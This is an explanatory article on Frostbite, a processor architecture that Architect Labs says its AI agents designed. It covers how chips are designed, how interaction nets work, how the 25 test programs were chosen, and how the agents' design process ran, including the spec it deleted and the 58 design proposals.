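# Frostbite, the processor architecture designed by Architect Labs' AI agents

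## What Architect Labs announced and how a processor is designed

Frostbite is a design for a general-purpose processor, the kind of chip that runs ordinary programs. The startup Architect Labs announced it on 18 November 2026. AI agents chose the architecture and carried the design through to the file of shapes that a factory would use to make the chip. These agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and checking results. Frostbite has its own instruction set (the list of operations a processor offers to software) and runs programs as interaction nets, which are graphs that compute by rewriting connected pairs of nodes.

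Architect Labs' announcement, *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), reports that Frostbite would have 4.59 times the performance per watt (work per second for each watt of power) of a conventional processor core, on average over 25 test programs. PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor* (2026) reports this figure along with 8.77 times the performance per area, which is work per second divided by the chip area used.

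Nobody has yet made a Frostbite chip. Dosi (2026) stressed in *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* that it exists only as a model and as a layout for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. Every measurement comes from simulation, so the figures are estimates, which engineers call pre-silicon. Such estimates are a normal part of chip design, and companies commit large sums based on them. Architect Labs compared Frostbite with only one core, which it has not named. This is a narrower comparison than some coverage implied; PC Format's headline compared Frostbite with the products on the market.

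Ebrahim Hussain and Aaditya Subedi founded Architect Labs, of Palo Alto, California, after meeting at Stanford and dropping out. Hussain had worked on custom chips at Apple and Tesla, and Subedi had researched the use of AI to verify code at Harvard. In June 2026 the company raised $24 million in seed funding, led by the venture firm Kindred Ventures. *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (Cherney, 2026) reports that it then had about 18 staff, and that a custom chip usually takes roughly two years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google pay that much, with design help from Broadcom and Marvell. Architect Labs wants to sell to customers who have no chip designers and bring only a workload, meaning the program they need to run fast. Its funding announcement (Architect Labs, 2026) compares this with how the Taiwanese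 manufacturer TSMC made chips for companies that had designs but no factory. Hussain told Cherney that the hardest part for such customers is working out what architecture their workload needs, rather than the layout. That helps to explain why a custom-chip company would publish a general-purpose processor. Two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, an AI accelerator that Architect Labs had announced in August, but the agents took over that step too for Frostbite.

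### From instruction set to tapeout

Most projects settle the instruction set early. Shilov (2026), in *Nuvacore reveals unconventional Core First CPU IP design strategy*, treated the startup Nuvacore's plan to delay the choice for as long as possible as unusual. A simple instruction set can be short. The Stanford MIPS processor of about 1983 had roughly 111 instructions, each 32 bits long, according to the chip company Esperanto Technologies (2024). They included 21 for arithmetic, 25 for jumping to another point in the program, 15 for loading data from memory and 10 for storing it. Mistakes in an instruction set last because every compiled program depends on it, and a new instruction set starts with almost no software. Programs compiled for x86 or Arm, the instruction sets of most computers and phones, will not run on Frostbite, as TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's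 over 4x more efficient* (2026) pointed out.

At the architecture stage, designers decide what the chip's large blocks are, how much memory sits beside them and how they connect. They work in a loop. *The Moonshot for Architecture 2.0* describes how architects build models or simulators, select workloads, reject weak candidates and revise their assumptions. One of its examples is whether to enlarge the L2 cache, a mid-sized store of recently used data. A larger cache avoids some trips to main memory, but it takes up more area and usually responds more slowly. A bad estimate or an unrepresentative workload can lead designers to choose the wrong design, and all the later effort then goes into building it.

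Microarchitecture is the internal plan of each block. Two processors with the same instruction set can have completely different microarchitectures. For example, one might multiply two numbers in three clock cycles with a large circuit, while another takes thirty with a small one. A clock cycle is the chip's basic unit of time, and a chip running at 500 MHz has 500 million of them a second. Designers can go wrong by giving too little area to a block that turns out to be a bottleneck, or by giving area to one that sits idle.

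Engineers then write the design in specialized languages such as Verilog, as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. SiliconANGLE's *Architect Labs nabs $24M to speed up chip design projects with AI* (2026) explained that lines of ordinary software run one after another, while pieces of Verilog are all active at once because the circuits they represent are too. This parallelism causes the typical bug, in which two blocks each work when tested alone, but one delivers a value a cycle later than the other expects it.

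Verification is the search for such bugs. Engineers simulate the RTL on many test cases, and for some parts they use formal verification, a mathematical method that covers every state the circuit can reach. Simulation alone cannot do that because there can be too many cases to test. For example, a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible pairs of inputs. A bug can still get through, as one did in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor. Intel took a charge of $475 million after that flaw came to light in 1994.

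In synthesis, software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates and estimates how fast the clock can run. If a chain of gates can't settle within one cycle, the designers have to slow the clock or go back and change the microarchitecture. Layout then places every gate and routes every wire, producing the GDS file, which contains the geometric shapes that the factory works from. Real wires add delay that synthesis can only approximate. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Frostbite reached 800 MHz at synthesis but 500 MHz in its final layout.

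The last stage is tapeout, when the company sends the layout to be manufactured. The factory uses the layout to make a set of masks and delivers chips some months later. A flaw found only then can require new masks and another wait, so the earlier stages include a lot of checking. Frostbite has not reached tapeout. Faisal reported that Architect Labs expects to need several tapeouts to bring its simulated figures into line with real chips.

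### How a conventional core finds work to do in parallel

A core is the part of a processor that runs a stream of instructions. The core fetches each instruction from memory, decodes it, reads its inputs, computes the result and writes it. In a pipeline these steps overlap, so while the core computes one instruction's result, it decodes the next instruction and fetches the one after that. The MIPS processor worked this way and could execute one instruction per clock cycle.

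To go faster than that, a core has to start more than one instruction in the same cycle. Engineers call such a core superscalar, and dual-issue if its limit is two. The difficulty is finding instructions that do not need each other's results. Take these four, where A to D are registers, the small storage slots inside the core:

1. Load a number from memory into A.
2. Add 5 to A and put the result in B.
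3. Load another number from memory into C.
4. Add 7 to C and put the result in D.

Instruction 2 has to wait for instruction 1, and instruction 4 for instruction 3. The two loads are independent of each other. Suppose that a load takes three cycles and an addition one, and that a dual-issue core can start two loads at once. The cycle in which each instruction starts then depends on the kind of core:

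| Instruction | Single-issue, in-order | Dual-issue, in-order | Dual-issue, out-of-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Add to get B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3. Load C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4. Add to get D | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| All finished after cycle | 8 | 7 | 4 |

An in-order core starts instructions strictly in program order. When instruction 2 has to wait, so does every instruction after it, and the second issue slot saves only one cycle. An out-of-order core checks later instructions and starts instruction 3 immediately, because everything that instruction needs is ready.

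A compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions, could swap instructions 2 and 3 in advance, and the in-order dual-issue core would then also finish in four cycles. But a compiler often lacks the information to do this safely or well. It cannot predict how long a load will take, because that depends on where the data is when the program runs. If the program stores a number just before instruction 3, the compiler may also be unable to determine whether that store changes the number instruction 3 loads. An out-of-order core can check the actual addresses while the program runs.

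That ability takes a lot of hardware. The core has to hold a pool of waiting instructions, track when each one's inputs arrive, and keep a list called the reorder buffer so that results still take effect in program order. Even the first check, for dependencies among instructions that arrive together, grows quickly with the size of the group. If each instruction reads two registers, the core must compare both with the destination of every earlier instruction in the group. A group of *w* instructions therefore needs *w*(*w* − 1) comparisons, which is 2 for a dual-issue core and 90 for one that takes ten instructions at a time. Arbel, a server processor described in NextSilicon's *Server-Class RISC-V*, is ten wide and has a reorder buffer with 480 entries.

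Most of a modern processor is devoted to getting the right data and instructions to the circuits that do arithmetic. Ilan Tayari, a co-founder of NextSilicon, said in The Next Platform's *NextSilicon Takes Aim At CPUs And GPUs With “Maverick-2” Dataflow Engine* that those circuits take up around 2 percent of a typical processor's area. The figure is probably low, since Tayari was promoting an alternative to conventional processors. Some of the other 98 percent is also memory that any design would need in some form.

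Architect Labs bases its case for Frostbite on this overhead. Ordinary programming languages let any piece of code change any shared variable, so compiled programs do not record which steps depend on which, and the hardware has to work that out every time the program runs. An interaction net keeps the dependencies explicit. This is a fair criticism of large out-of-order cores, but it doesn't fully explain the 4.59, because the reference core that Architect Labs compared Frostbite with is a small one. Architect Labs describes it as a modern superscalar processor, a term that covers everything from a dual-issue core to something like Arbel. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, identified it as an in-order core, Faisal added that it is dual-issue, and TechSpot likened it to the small cores that phones use for light background tasks.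 An in-order core has no out-of-order machinery, so Frostbite's measured advantage cannot come from leaving such machinery out.

### Caches and coherence

The other overhead Architect Labs wants to cut is in memory. The three-cycle load in the example was optimistic. Fetching a number from main memory, which sits on separate chips, can take hundreds of cycles, and a core that waited that long for every load would spend almost all its time waiting. Processors therefore keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the same chip as the core. Caches usually come in several levels, from a tiny L1 next to the core to a larger, slower L3 that many cores share.

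Caches take up area because fast memory normally needs six transistors per bit. One megabyte takes about 50 million transistors, not counting the labels that record which part of main memory each piece of cached data came from. Caches also draw power, because a lookup typically reads several labels at once to find a match and the transistors leak a little current even when idle.

With more than one core, caches can also hold different values for the same variable. Suppose two cores each have a cached copy of a variable whose value is 0, and the first core changes its copy to 1. The second core would go on computing with 0. Cache coherence is the guarantee that this does not happen. In the usual scheme, before a core writes to a variable, it must get every other core to discard its copy and wait for confirmation.

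This also takes area and power, and more of both as the number of cores grows. The chip must record which cores hold each block of cached data. In the simplest version, a 64-core processor stores one bit per core for every block. Blocks are commonly 64 bytes, or 512 bits, so the record adds an eighth to the storage, though real designs compress it. The messages also use energy to cross the chip, and cores have to wait for them.

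In an interaction net every value has exactly one owner, so no second copy can go out of date. Architect Labs argues that data can then sit in small local memories beside the circuits that use it, which would remove much of the area and power that conventional chips devote to caches, and much of the complexity of keeping them coherent. Frostbite still has caches, since the unit the company benchmarked, called a quad, consists of four small processing tiles and four L3 cache nodes. Savings on coherence traffic also seem unlikely to account for a large part of the 4.59, because a single reference core has no other cores to stay coherent with.

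## Interaction nets, the model of computation Frostbite runs

Yves Lafont introduced interaction nets in 1990. In this model, a program is a graph of nodes and wires. Running it means replacing parts of the graph, two nodes at a time, until nothing more can change, and the remaining graph is the result. The model has no memory addresses or ordered list of instructions. Architect Labs credits Frostbite's gains to the explicit dependencies and single ownership described earlier, and to locality, meaning that each rewrite touches only a small part of the graph. All three properties come from Lafont's restrictions on how nodes connect.

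### Nodes, ports and rules

A node has a type, such as Add, which fixes its number of ports, the points where wires attach. Every node has exactly one principal port and may also have auxiliary ports. *Parallel Evaluation of Interaction Nets* (Mackie and Sato, 2016) defines a net as a graph in which no port has more than one wire. A port without a wire is free, and the net's inputs and outputs attach there.

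Two nodes form an active pair when a wire joins their principal ports. Only active pairs can change. Any two node types have at most one rewrite rule, which replaces the two nodes with a small net attached to the same outside wires and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

Active pairs never overlap, because each node has only one principal port and that port can hold only one wire. So if a net contains active pairs P and Q, rewriting P leaves both nodes of Q in place and still joined to each other. Rewriting P and then Q therefore gives the same net as rewriting Q and then P.

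This property is called confluence. Because consecutive steps can swap places, a series of swaps turns any complete run of the program into any other. All complete runs therefore end in the same net after the same number of rewrites, and a machine can rewrite many pairs at once without changing the answer.

Each node must have only one principal port. If a node B had two, one joined to A and the other to C, rewriting A with B would remove B and leave C without a partner, so the result would depend on which pair was rewritten first. Conventional programs have the same problem when two threads (streams of instructions running side by side) change the same variable. If the variable starts at 3, and one thread doubles it while the other adds 1, it can end as 7 or 8.

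### Adding two and three

A standard example is addition in unary, where a number is a chain of nodes. Z stands for zero and S for "one more than", so 2 is S(S(Z)) and 3 is S(S(S(Z))). Z has only its principal port. S also has an auxiliary port, which leads to the rest of the number. Add has its principal port towards the first number and two auxiliary ports, one for the second number and one for the result. Two rules are enough:

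- Add(S x, y) → S(Add(x, y))
- Add(Z, y) → y

To compute 2 + 3, a wire joins Add's principal port to the outermost S of the 2. The 3 hangs from one of Add's auxiliary ports, so it doesn't form an active pair with Add. The net then runs like this:

1. Add and the outermost S of the 2 are the only active pair. The first rule removes them and puts a new S on the result wire, with a new Add behind it. The net is now S(Add(S(Z), 3)).
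2. The new Add faces the remaining S, and the same rule applies. The net is now S(S(Add(Z, 3))).
3. Add faces Z. The second rule removes both and joins their wires, which attaches the 3 directly to the two S nodes. The result is S(S(3)), or 5.

That makes three rewrites. When the first number is *n*, addition takes *n* + 1 rewrites, however large the second number is, because neither rule depends on the second number's value.

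Placing a second sum, 1 + 1, in the same net, with no wire between the two sums, adds two rewrites, for a total of five. Each sum has an active pair at the start, so a machine that rewrites every available pair in each step does two rewrites in the first step, two in the second, and the last rewrite of 2 + 3 in the third. Neither a programmer nor the hardware has to work out that the sums are independent, because the lack of a wire between them already shows it.

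### The critical path

Those two sums take at least three steps on any hardware, because each rewrite of 2 + 3 needs the Add node that the previous one created. The longest such chain in a program is its critical path. The total number of rewrites divided by the length of the critical path is the average number of pairs ready at each step, and also the maximum speedup from parallel hardware. For the two sums it is 5/3, or about 1.7.

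Architect Labs' example is a search for ways to place five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. As an interaction net, the search takes 3,183 rewrites and has a critical path of 262 steps, so about 12 pairs are ready at each step on average. The problem suits the model well because every square where the first queen could go opens a branch of the search, and the branches do not depend on each other's results.

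A real machine has a limited number of units that can each do one rewrite at a time. With *p* units it needs at least 3,183/*p* steps, and never fewer than 262. If no unit sits idle while a pair is ready, a standard result in scheduling theory also gives an upper limit of 262 + (3,183 − 262)/*p* steps:

| Rewriting units | Fewest steps possible | Most steps needed | Speed-up over one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
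| 1 | 3,183 | 3,183 | 1 |
| 4 | 796 | 992 | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| 12 | 266 | 505 | 6.3 to 12.0 |
| 100 | 262 | 291 | 10.9 to 12.1 |

The range at 12 units is wide because 12 is only an average. A search usually starts with a few ready pairs, spreads out and narrows again as the results come together, so 12 units would be too few at some moments and too many at others.

These speed-ups are relative to running the same net one pair at a time. Architect Labs presents the net alongside a C++ program that visits positions one after another, but their relative speed also depends on how long one rewrite takes and how many instructions the C++ program needs.

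### Copying and erasing

A wire has two ends, so a value at one end has exactly one user at the other. This restriction is called linearity. Ordinary programs use many values several times and some not at all, so nets need extra nodes that copy and erase values.

In the unary example, a copying node's principal port faces the number, and its two auxiliary ports are for the copies. When the node meets an S, the rule puts one S on each output and moves the copying node to the rest of the number. When it meets Z, it leaves a Z on each output and disappears. Copying 3 takes four rewrites and adding the two copies takes another four, so doubling 3 takes eight. The addition can begin as soon as the first S comes out, so the eight rewrites can be done in five parallel steps. An erasing node works through a number in the same way, removing one node at a time.

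Copying a large structure like this takes work proportional to its size. A conventional core can read the same variable twice without copying it. Giving every value one owner therefore requires extra rewrites, but it ensures that no rewrite can change a value that another part of the program still uses.

### From Vine to a running net

Lafont's 1990 model leaves the choice of node types to whoever designs the net. A processor could not have a circuit for every type that a programmer might invent, but it does not need one. Lafont showed in 1997 that three types are enough for any computation. They are the constructor, the duplicator and the eraser, and the programming wiki XXIIVV sums up their behaviour in four rules:

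- Two constructors, or two duplicators, remove each other and join up their wires.
- A constructor and a duplicator pass through each other, and each comes out as two copies.
- An eraser that meets either of them removes it and leaves an eraser on each of its outgoing wires.
- Two erasers remove each other.

A function call shows how these simple rules can run a program. One constructor represents the function and has wires to its parameter and its body. Another represents the call and has wires to the argument and to the place where the result should go. When the two meet, they disappear, leaving the argument wired to the parameter and the body wired to the place for the result.

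Programmers can write ordinary-looking code and have a compiler translate it into interaction nets. Architect Labs cites Vine, an experimental language, as an example. InfoQ's *New Programming Language Vine Based on Interaction Nets* describes a syntax influenced by the language Rust, with the usual loops and if-else statements. The compiler reads the source text into a tree, checks its types, simplifies its control flow and produces nets in a lower-level language called Ivy. According to Vine's *Fork and Drop*, the language automatically copies any value that a program uses more than once and erases any value that it never uses.

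An Ivy program is a set of named nets. It runs on the IVM, a program for ordinary processors that carries out the rewrites. According to Vine's *IVM Overview*, the IVM starts with one active pair: the name of the main net and a node that stands for the outside world. Rewriting that pair replaces the name with the net itself, which creates more active pairs, and the IVM keeps rewriting until no active pairs are left.

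Vine's *Ivy’s Interaction System* extends Lafont's three types with nodes for names, numbers and outside operations, and sorts the rewrites into seven kinds. Vine's *Statistics* gives the counts from a sample run of 11,106,946 rewrites:

| Kind of rewrite | What it does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annihilate | Removes two nodes of the same type and joins their wires | 4,319,083 | 38.9% |
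| Call | Does arithmetic or another outside operation | 3,227,767 | 29.1% |
| Copy | Puts a copy of a value or an eraser on each of the other node's wires | 2,378,685 | 21.4% |
| Expand | Replaces a name with the net it stands for | 556,910 | 5.0% |
| Erase | Removes two nodes that have no auxiliary ports | 315,132 | 2.8% |
| Branch | Tests a value and chooses one of two wires | 275,619 | 2.5% |
| Commute | Passes two nodes of different types through each other, copying both | 33,750 | 0.3% |

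Copying and erasing made up about a quarter of this run, and other programs could need much more or less. Linearity also kept memory use low in this run. The program allocated about 243 million bytes over its lifetime but never held more than 784 bytes at once, because the IVM could reuse each node's space as soon as a rewrite removed the node. The IVM therefore needed no garbage collector, the part of many language systems that periodically searches memory for data the program has finished with.

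A working set that small would fit easily in the local memories that Architect Labs proposes. But the size of the working set depends heavily on the program. For example, a program that sorts a million numbers has to store all of them.

### Numbers, arrays, and input and output

Unary numbers help explain nets but are too slow for practical use, since adding a number to a million would take a million and one rewrites. Practical systems instead store an ordinary binary number in a single node and use the processor's arithmetic circuits to add. Vine's *Extrinsics* lists 32-bit whole numbers and 32-bit floating-point numbers, and Vine also uses the whole numbers to represent characters and true-or-false values.

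Arrays are harder to represent. A program can go straight to any element of an array, which is a block of memory, by calculating the element's address, but a pure net has no addresses. It can store the elements in a chain or a tree of nodes instead. Reaching one element in a balanced tree of 1,024 takes ten levels, while a conventional core needs only a short calculation and a load. Ivy's built-in outside values do not include an array.

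The best evidence on how much this slows programs down comes from HVM2, an earlier system that ran interaction nets on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In *HVM2*, Taelin (2024) reported that the system was about 5 times slower on a single thread than GHC, the main compiler for the functional language Haskell. The gap could grow to 100 times on programs that relied on loops and modifiable arrays, neither of which HVM2 had yet. Taelin expected arrays to be easy to add. A linear value has one owner, so a program can change an array in place without the risk that another part is still reading the old version. Frostbite can't avoid the problem, because its test programs include matrix multiplication and radix sort, which normally work on arrays.

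A machine can do two independent sums in either order, but it must perform input and output in sequence, or the letters of a word could print in the wrong order. Vine enforces the sequence with linearity. A program receives a single handle to the outside world, which it can neither copy nor discard. Each printing operation takes the handle and returns it for the next one to use, so the operations happen in order.

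### Why ordinary processors run nets slowly

In 2024, Taelin measured how fast HVM2 could rewrite nets on existing hardware. It reached 400 million rewrites a second on one thread of an Apple M3 Max processor, 5,200 million on 16 threads, and 74,000 million on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics chip running 32,768 threads. The graphics chip was 185 times as fast as the single Apple thread, although each of its threads was about 177 times slower.

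The M3 Max runs at about 4 GHz, so its single thread needed roughly ten clock cycles for each rewrite. A conventional program can add two numbers already in registers in one cycle, and a modern core can do several such additions at once. *An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* (Hassan, Mackie and Sato, 2015) explains that a rewrite takes time because it has to build the new piece of net, connect it to the old one and free the space of the two nodes it replaced. Nearly all of that work is moving data in and out of memory.

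Running many rewrites at once on a real machine requires coordination, which takes time. *Δ-Nets* (2025) observes that interaction rules are local and so need no synchronization, but this is true only of the mathematical model. Two active pairs share no nodes, but a wire may connect them. If two cores rewrite the pairs at the same moment, each tries to reattach its end of the wire to a node that the other is removing. HVM2 handles this with atomic operations, which a processor guarantees to complete without interference from other cores. They are slower than ordinary reads and writes, especially when the cores are far apart. The web page *inet processor* cites this overhead as one reason to build a dedicated chip.

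Graphics chips also slow down when neighbouring threads have different rules to apply. The chips run threads in groups that must carry out the same instruction together, so threads with different rules take turns. Taelin found that this limited a sorting program to 1,300 million rewrites a second. The rate rose to 12,000 million after Taelin marked which function calls the threads should share out, so that neighbours usually had the same kind of work.

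Memory made almost as large a difference. On the RTX 4090, the small memory beside each group of threads is up to a hundred times faster than the main memory. Keeping new nodes there raised the speed of one test from about 13 billion to 54 billion rewrites a second. This roughly fourfold gain is good evidence for Architect Labs' plan to keep data in local memories, though it comes from a single test that kept most of its work local.

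A chip made for nets could go further than software on a graphics chip. It could carry out each rule with a fixed circuit instead of a sequence of instructions, let each unit apply its own rule, and keep a queue of active pairs in hardware. It would still need some way to resolve the wires between units. Tendrils Compute, a startup in Cambridge, is also pursuing a processor based on interaction nets and raised $30 million for it in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026) noted that the processor had no benchmarks yet.

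A chip that rewrites nets quickly must still make up for the extra work they involve before it gains anything over a conventional core running conventionally compiled code. On a four-core processor, Mackie and Sato compared Inpla, Sato's program for running nets, with programs produced by a conventional compiler for the language Standard ML. Inpla took 10.22 seconds to compute a Fibonacci number on one thread and 4.40 on four, while the Standard ML program took 0.66. Inpla did better at sorting 20,000 numbers with a simple method called bubble sort, taking 8.93 seconds on one thread and 2.98 on four, against 8.38 for Standard ML.

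### Programs that stay sequential

Some nets have only one active pair at a time, and for them parallel hardware is useless. Whether this happens can depend on details that look unimportant. Mackie and Sato compared the addition rules above with a version whose first rule is Add(S x, y) → Add(x, S y). It gives the same answers, but it moves each S over to the second number and releases nothing until the end. Their formulas give these costs for adding 2, 3 and 1:

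| Expression | How Add delivers its result | Rewrites | Parallel steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 + 3) + 1 | All at the end | 9 | 9 |
| (2 + 3) + 1 | One S at a time | 9 | 7 |
| 2 + (3 + 1) | Either way | 7 | 4 |

With the original rules, the second addition in (2 + 3) + 1 can start on the first S while the first addition is still running. Moving the brackets to get 2 + (3 + 1) lets the additions overlap more, because neither has to wait for the other.

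Architect Labs says that nobody rewrote the five-queens program to make it parallel. That is plausible for a search that already divides into branches, but not every program will become parallel without a rewrite. Ordinary binary numbers remove one source of parallelism, because an addition cannot pass on part of its result before it finishes. Mackie and Sato saw this with the Ackermann function, which feeds the results of its own calls into further calls. On binary numbers, running every ready pair at once took almost as many steps as running one pair at a time. They got a clear benefit only after redesigning the rules so that a call could signal, before it finished, that its result was greater than zero.

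A large number of ready pairs can also include wasted work, because HVM2 rewrites every ready pair, even in a branch whose result the program never uses. Taelin gives the example of a function that returns 0 when its input is 0 and otherwise calls itself with the input reduced by 1. Translated directly, this function never stops, because HVM2 keeps expanding the next call without waiting for the test that would have discarded it. Putting the two cases in separate named nets fixes this, because those nets expand only when the program reaches them.

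Other programs solve problems that require steps to run in a particular order. SHA-256, a standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, processes each block of data in 64 rounds, and each round starts from the result of the one before. A few operations within a round are independent, but the rounds have to run one after another in any model of computation. Architect Labs put SHA-256 in a group of test programs with long sequential chains. Frostbite can gain little on programs like these by doing more rewrites at once, so any large advantage has to come from making each rewrite faster or making it use less energy.

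## How the agents designed it and what people decided

Frostbite's design began with people deciding which programs it should run well. TechSpot reports that they picked 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them, the search set, to tune the design. Architect Labs kept the other 15, the held-out set, for the final evaluation, to find out whether the design also suited programs the agents hadn't used to tune it.

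### The 25 test programs

Architect Labs sorted the programs into five groups by how their work is structured. Parallel programs have many independent pieces of work available at once, and staged programs do parallel work in rounds. Sequential programs are long chains of dependent steps. Branching programs take different steps depending on the data, and recursive programs call themselves on smaller versions of the same problem.

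| Group | Program | What it does | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Matrix multiplication | Multiplies two grids of numbers | Search |
| Parallel | ChaCha20 | Encrypts data | Search |
| Parallel | Sparse matrix-vector product | Multiplies a grid that is mostly zeros by a list of numbers | Search |
| Parallel | 2D convolution | Filters an image | Held out |
| Parallel | Radix sort | Sorts numbers digit by digit | Held out |
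| Parallel | Principal component analysis (PCA) | Finds the directions in which data varies most | Held out, added later |
| Staged | Fast Fourier transform (FFT) | Splits a signal into frequencies | Search |
| Staged | Binomial | Probably prices a financial option from a tree of possible share prices | Search |
| Staged | Longest common subsequence | Finds the longest series of symbols that two texts share | Held out |
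| Staged | Breadth-first search | Explores a network outward from one point | Held out |
| Staged | K-means (listed as "emeans", apparently a slip) | Groups similar data points | Held out |
| Staged | LU solve | Solves a set of linear equations | Held out, added later |
| Staged | Finite element analysis | Calculates, for example, how an object bends, by dividing it into small pieces | Held out, added later |
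| Sequential | Biquad | Filters sound | Search |
| Sequential | SHA-256 | Computes a file's fingerprint | Search |
| Sequential | Huffman coding | Compresses data by giving common symbols short codes | Held out |
| Sequential | Kalman filter | Estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements | Held out, added later |
| Branching | JSON | Handles a common text format for data | Search |
| Branching | Random forest | Classifies data by a vote among decision trees | Held out |
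| Branching | LZ4 | Decompresses data | Held out, added later |
| Recursive | Merge sort | Sorts two halves of a list, then merges them | Search |
| Recursive | N queens | Places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another | Search |
| Recursive | Quicksort | Sorts a list by dividing it around a chosen value | Held out |
| Recursive | K-d tree | Organizes points in space for fast searching | Held out |
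| Recursive | Fibonacci | Computes a Fibonacci number | Held out |

The announcement is inconsistent about when the company chose these programs. Its abstract lists 25 "initially chosen" workloads, but its account of the process describes adding five more practical ones to the held-out set later, which means the original suite had 20 programs, ten in each set.

The timing matters because a held-out program is a fair test only if nobody decides to include it after seeing how well the design runs it. A company that tried ten extra programs and kept the best five would raise its average without tuning the design. There is no sign that Architect Labs did this, and it had a good reason to add practical programs, since Fibonacci and quicksort are textbook exercises. Averaging the ten original held-out programs separately would show whether the additions changed the average.

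Several held-out programs also closely resemble one in the search set. Quicksort and merge sort both divide a list and call themselves on the parts. Convolution and matrix multiplication both mostly multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products, and a Kalman filter, like a biquad, updates a stored state with each new measurement. The held-out set is therefore a good test of whether the agents fitted the design to ten particular programs, but a weaker test of whether Frostbite suits very different software, such as a database or a web browser. The programs are also small, with the FFT, radix sort and LU programs 64 times smaller than in SPLASH-2, the benchmark suite they follow.

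### Exploration and the 141-page document

The agents then looked for an architecture by gathering ideas from research papers and existing benchmarks, comparing them using models written in Python, and narrowing them to one concept. The result was a 141-page PDF that covered the programming model, the chip's main blocks and the runtime, which manages a program while it runs.

Once the agents had produced the first RTL, many of the PDF's numbers turned out to be wrong, and the team deleted the file. Architect Labs describes the numbers as far off, while TechSpot calls many of them physically impossible.

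An early model can easily produce an impossible number, because it is a short program that counts events and multiplies them by the resources each is assumed to use. For example, a model might assume that each tile can do one rewrite per clock cycle. A rewrite reads two nodes and may write four new ones. A simple block of on-chip memory can do one read or one write per cycle, so a tile with one such block would need up to six cycles per rewrite. Designers can spread the nodes over several blocks or use memory that allows several accesses at once, but the tile then uses more area and power than the model assumed.

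Errors like this multiply. If an estimate of performance per watt is the product of four factors, and each is 25 percent too optimistic, the estimate is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times too high, so a true advantage of 1.9 would look like 4.6. Architect Labs did not take its published figures from the PDF, so this is not evidence that they are wrong by as much. But because errors can multiply this way, an estimate made before a circuit exists is a poor basis for a performance claim.

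The way the agents used the estimates could add a further bias, because picking the best-scoring of many ideas tends to favor one whose estimate was too favorable. If the estimates for ten equally good ideas have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 30 percent, the best-looking idea will on average seem about 46 percent better than it is. Errors that affect every idea equally, such as leaving out wire delay, do not change the ranking.

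The agents chose interaction nets before they had RTL, so their other ideas never went through the check that exposed the PDF's errors. The case for choosing interaction nets over them is therefore weaker than the case for the finished design, and one of the other ideas might have made a better processor.

Deleting the PDF was still sensible, because an agent that found it later could have treated a wrong number as a requirement and designed a block around it. The mistake was also cheap to correct, since nobody had paid for masks yet. Publishing the PDF beside the final measurements would help readers see which kinds of estimates the agents get wrong.

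### A specification language for agents

The next description of the chip was more formal. Faisal reports that the team built its own specification language, ASL, to keep the agents from drifting into ambiguous English. It then used ASL to write Arcmodel, the model of the whole Frostbite system. (Arm has a specification language with the same initials, but Faisal describes this one as in-house.)

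Instructions in English can leave details unspecified. For example, "an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour" describes roughly what Frostbite's tiles do, but it doesn't specify how much work makes a tile busy, what happens when two idle tiles request work from the same neighbour at once, or when the busy tile should delete the work it gives away.

Suppose one agent designs the giving side, which deletes an active pair as soon as it sends it, and another designs the receiving side, which rejects a pair when its queue is full. Each circuit follows the sentence, but together they will sometimes lose a pair, and then the program will never finish. An exact rule would prevent this, such as making the giver keep its copy until the receiver confirms. Human engineers often settle such questions by talking to each other, but agents working separately may have only the project's files to rely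 on.

MLSysBook's *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* makes a general case for an explicit layer of this kind, between the reasoning about what to build and the RTL, that architects, reviewers and AI systems can all read. Much of that reasoning is still on whiteboards and in spreadsheets and ordinary-language specifications, where automated tools cannot reliably use it.

A specification with an exact meaning can also run on a computer as a simulator, and engineers can check the RTL against it. Arcmodel is probably the "fast software model of the whole chip" that TechSpot describes, although neither TechSpot nor Faisal makes the connection. But an exact specification can still be wrong. If Arcmodel has an eraser leave a wire in place when it should remove it, a circuit that matches Arcmodel perfectly will have the same fault.

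### 58 proposals, 37 kept

With a common model in place, swarms of agents proposed changes in parallel. They worked in separate worktrees, copies of the project's files that the version-control program Git keeps on different branches. An agent could change the compiler, the instruction set or a circuit without affecting the others' work, and discard the branch if the change failed. According to Faisal, Architect Labs considered 58 design ideas and kept 37.

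Two changes that each improve a design on their own may not improve it further when combined. For example, a small buffer in each tile might remove 40 percent of its memory reads, and a new compiler step might also remove 40 percent. If they remove reads independently, together they remove 64 percent. If they remove the same reads, the total stays at 40 percent and the buffer wastes area. Agents testing in separate worktrees would not notice the overlap, because each would measure its change against a version without the other change.

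The agents would need to test the combined version to catch this. Architect Labs' project timeline ends with ablations, experiments that remove one feature at a time to measure what it contributes. In this example, removing the buffer from the finished design would not change the number of memory reads, showing that the chip did not need the buffer.

A smaller project offers a rough comparison. AI Beat's *When the Agent Designs the Chip* describes auto-arch-tournament, in which an agent proposed changes to the RTL of a processor that uses the existing RISC-V instruction set. Each change had to pass formal verification. The project kept 10 of 73 proposals and raised the processor's score on the CoreMark benchmark by 92 percent in under ten hours, a compounded average of about 7 percent for each change it kept.

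The gap between 64 and 14 percent doesn't show that Architect Labs' agents had better ideas. The 58 ideas may all have passed some informal screening already, and an idea such as a new memory layout is a much larger change than a typical RTL edit. Architect Labs may also have kept some changes for reasons other than speed, such as making the chip easier to verify.

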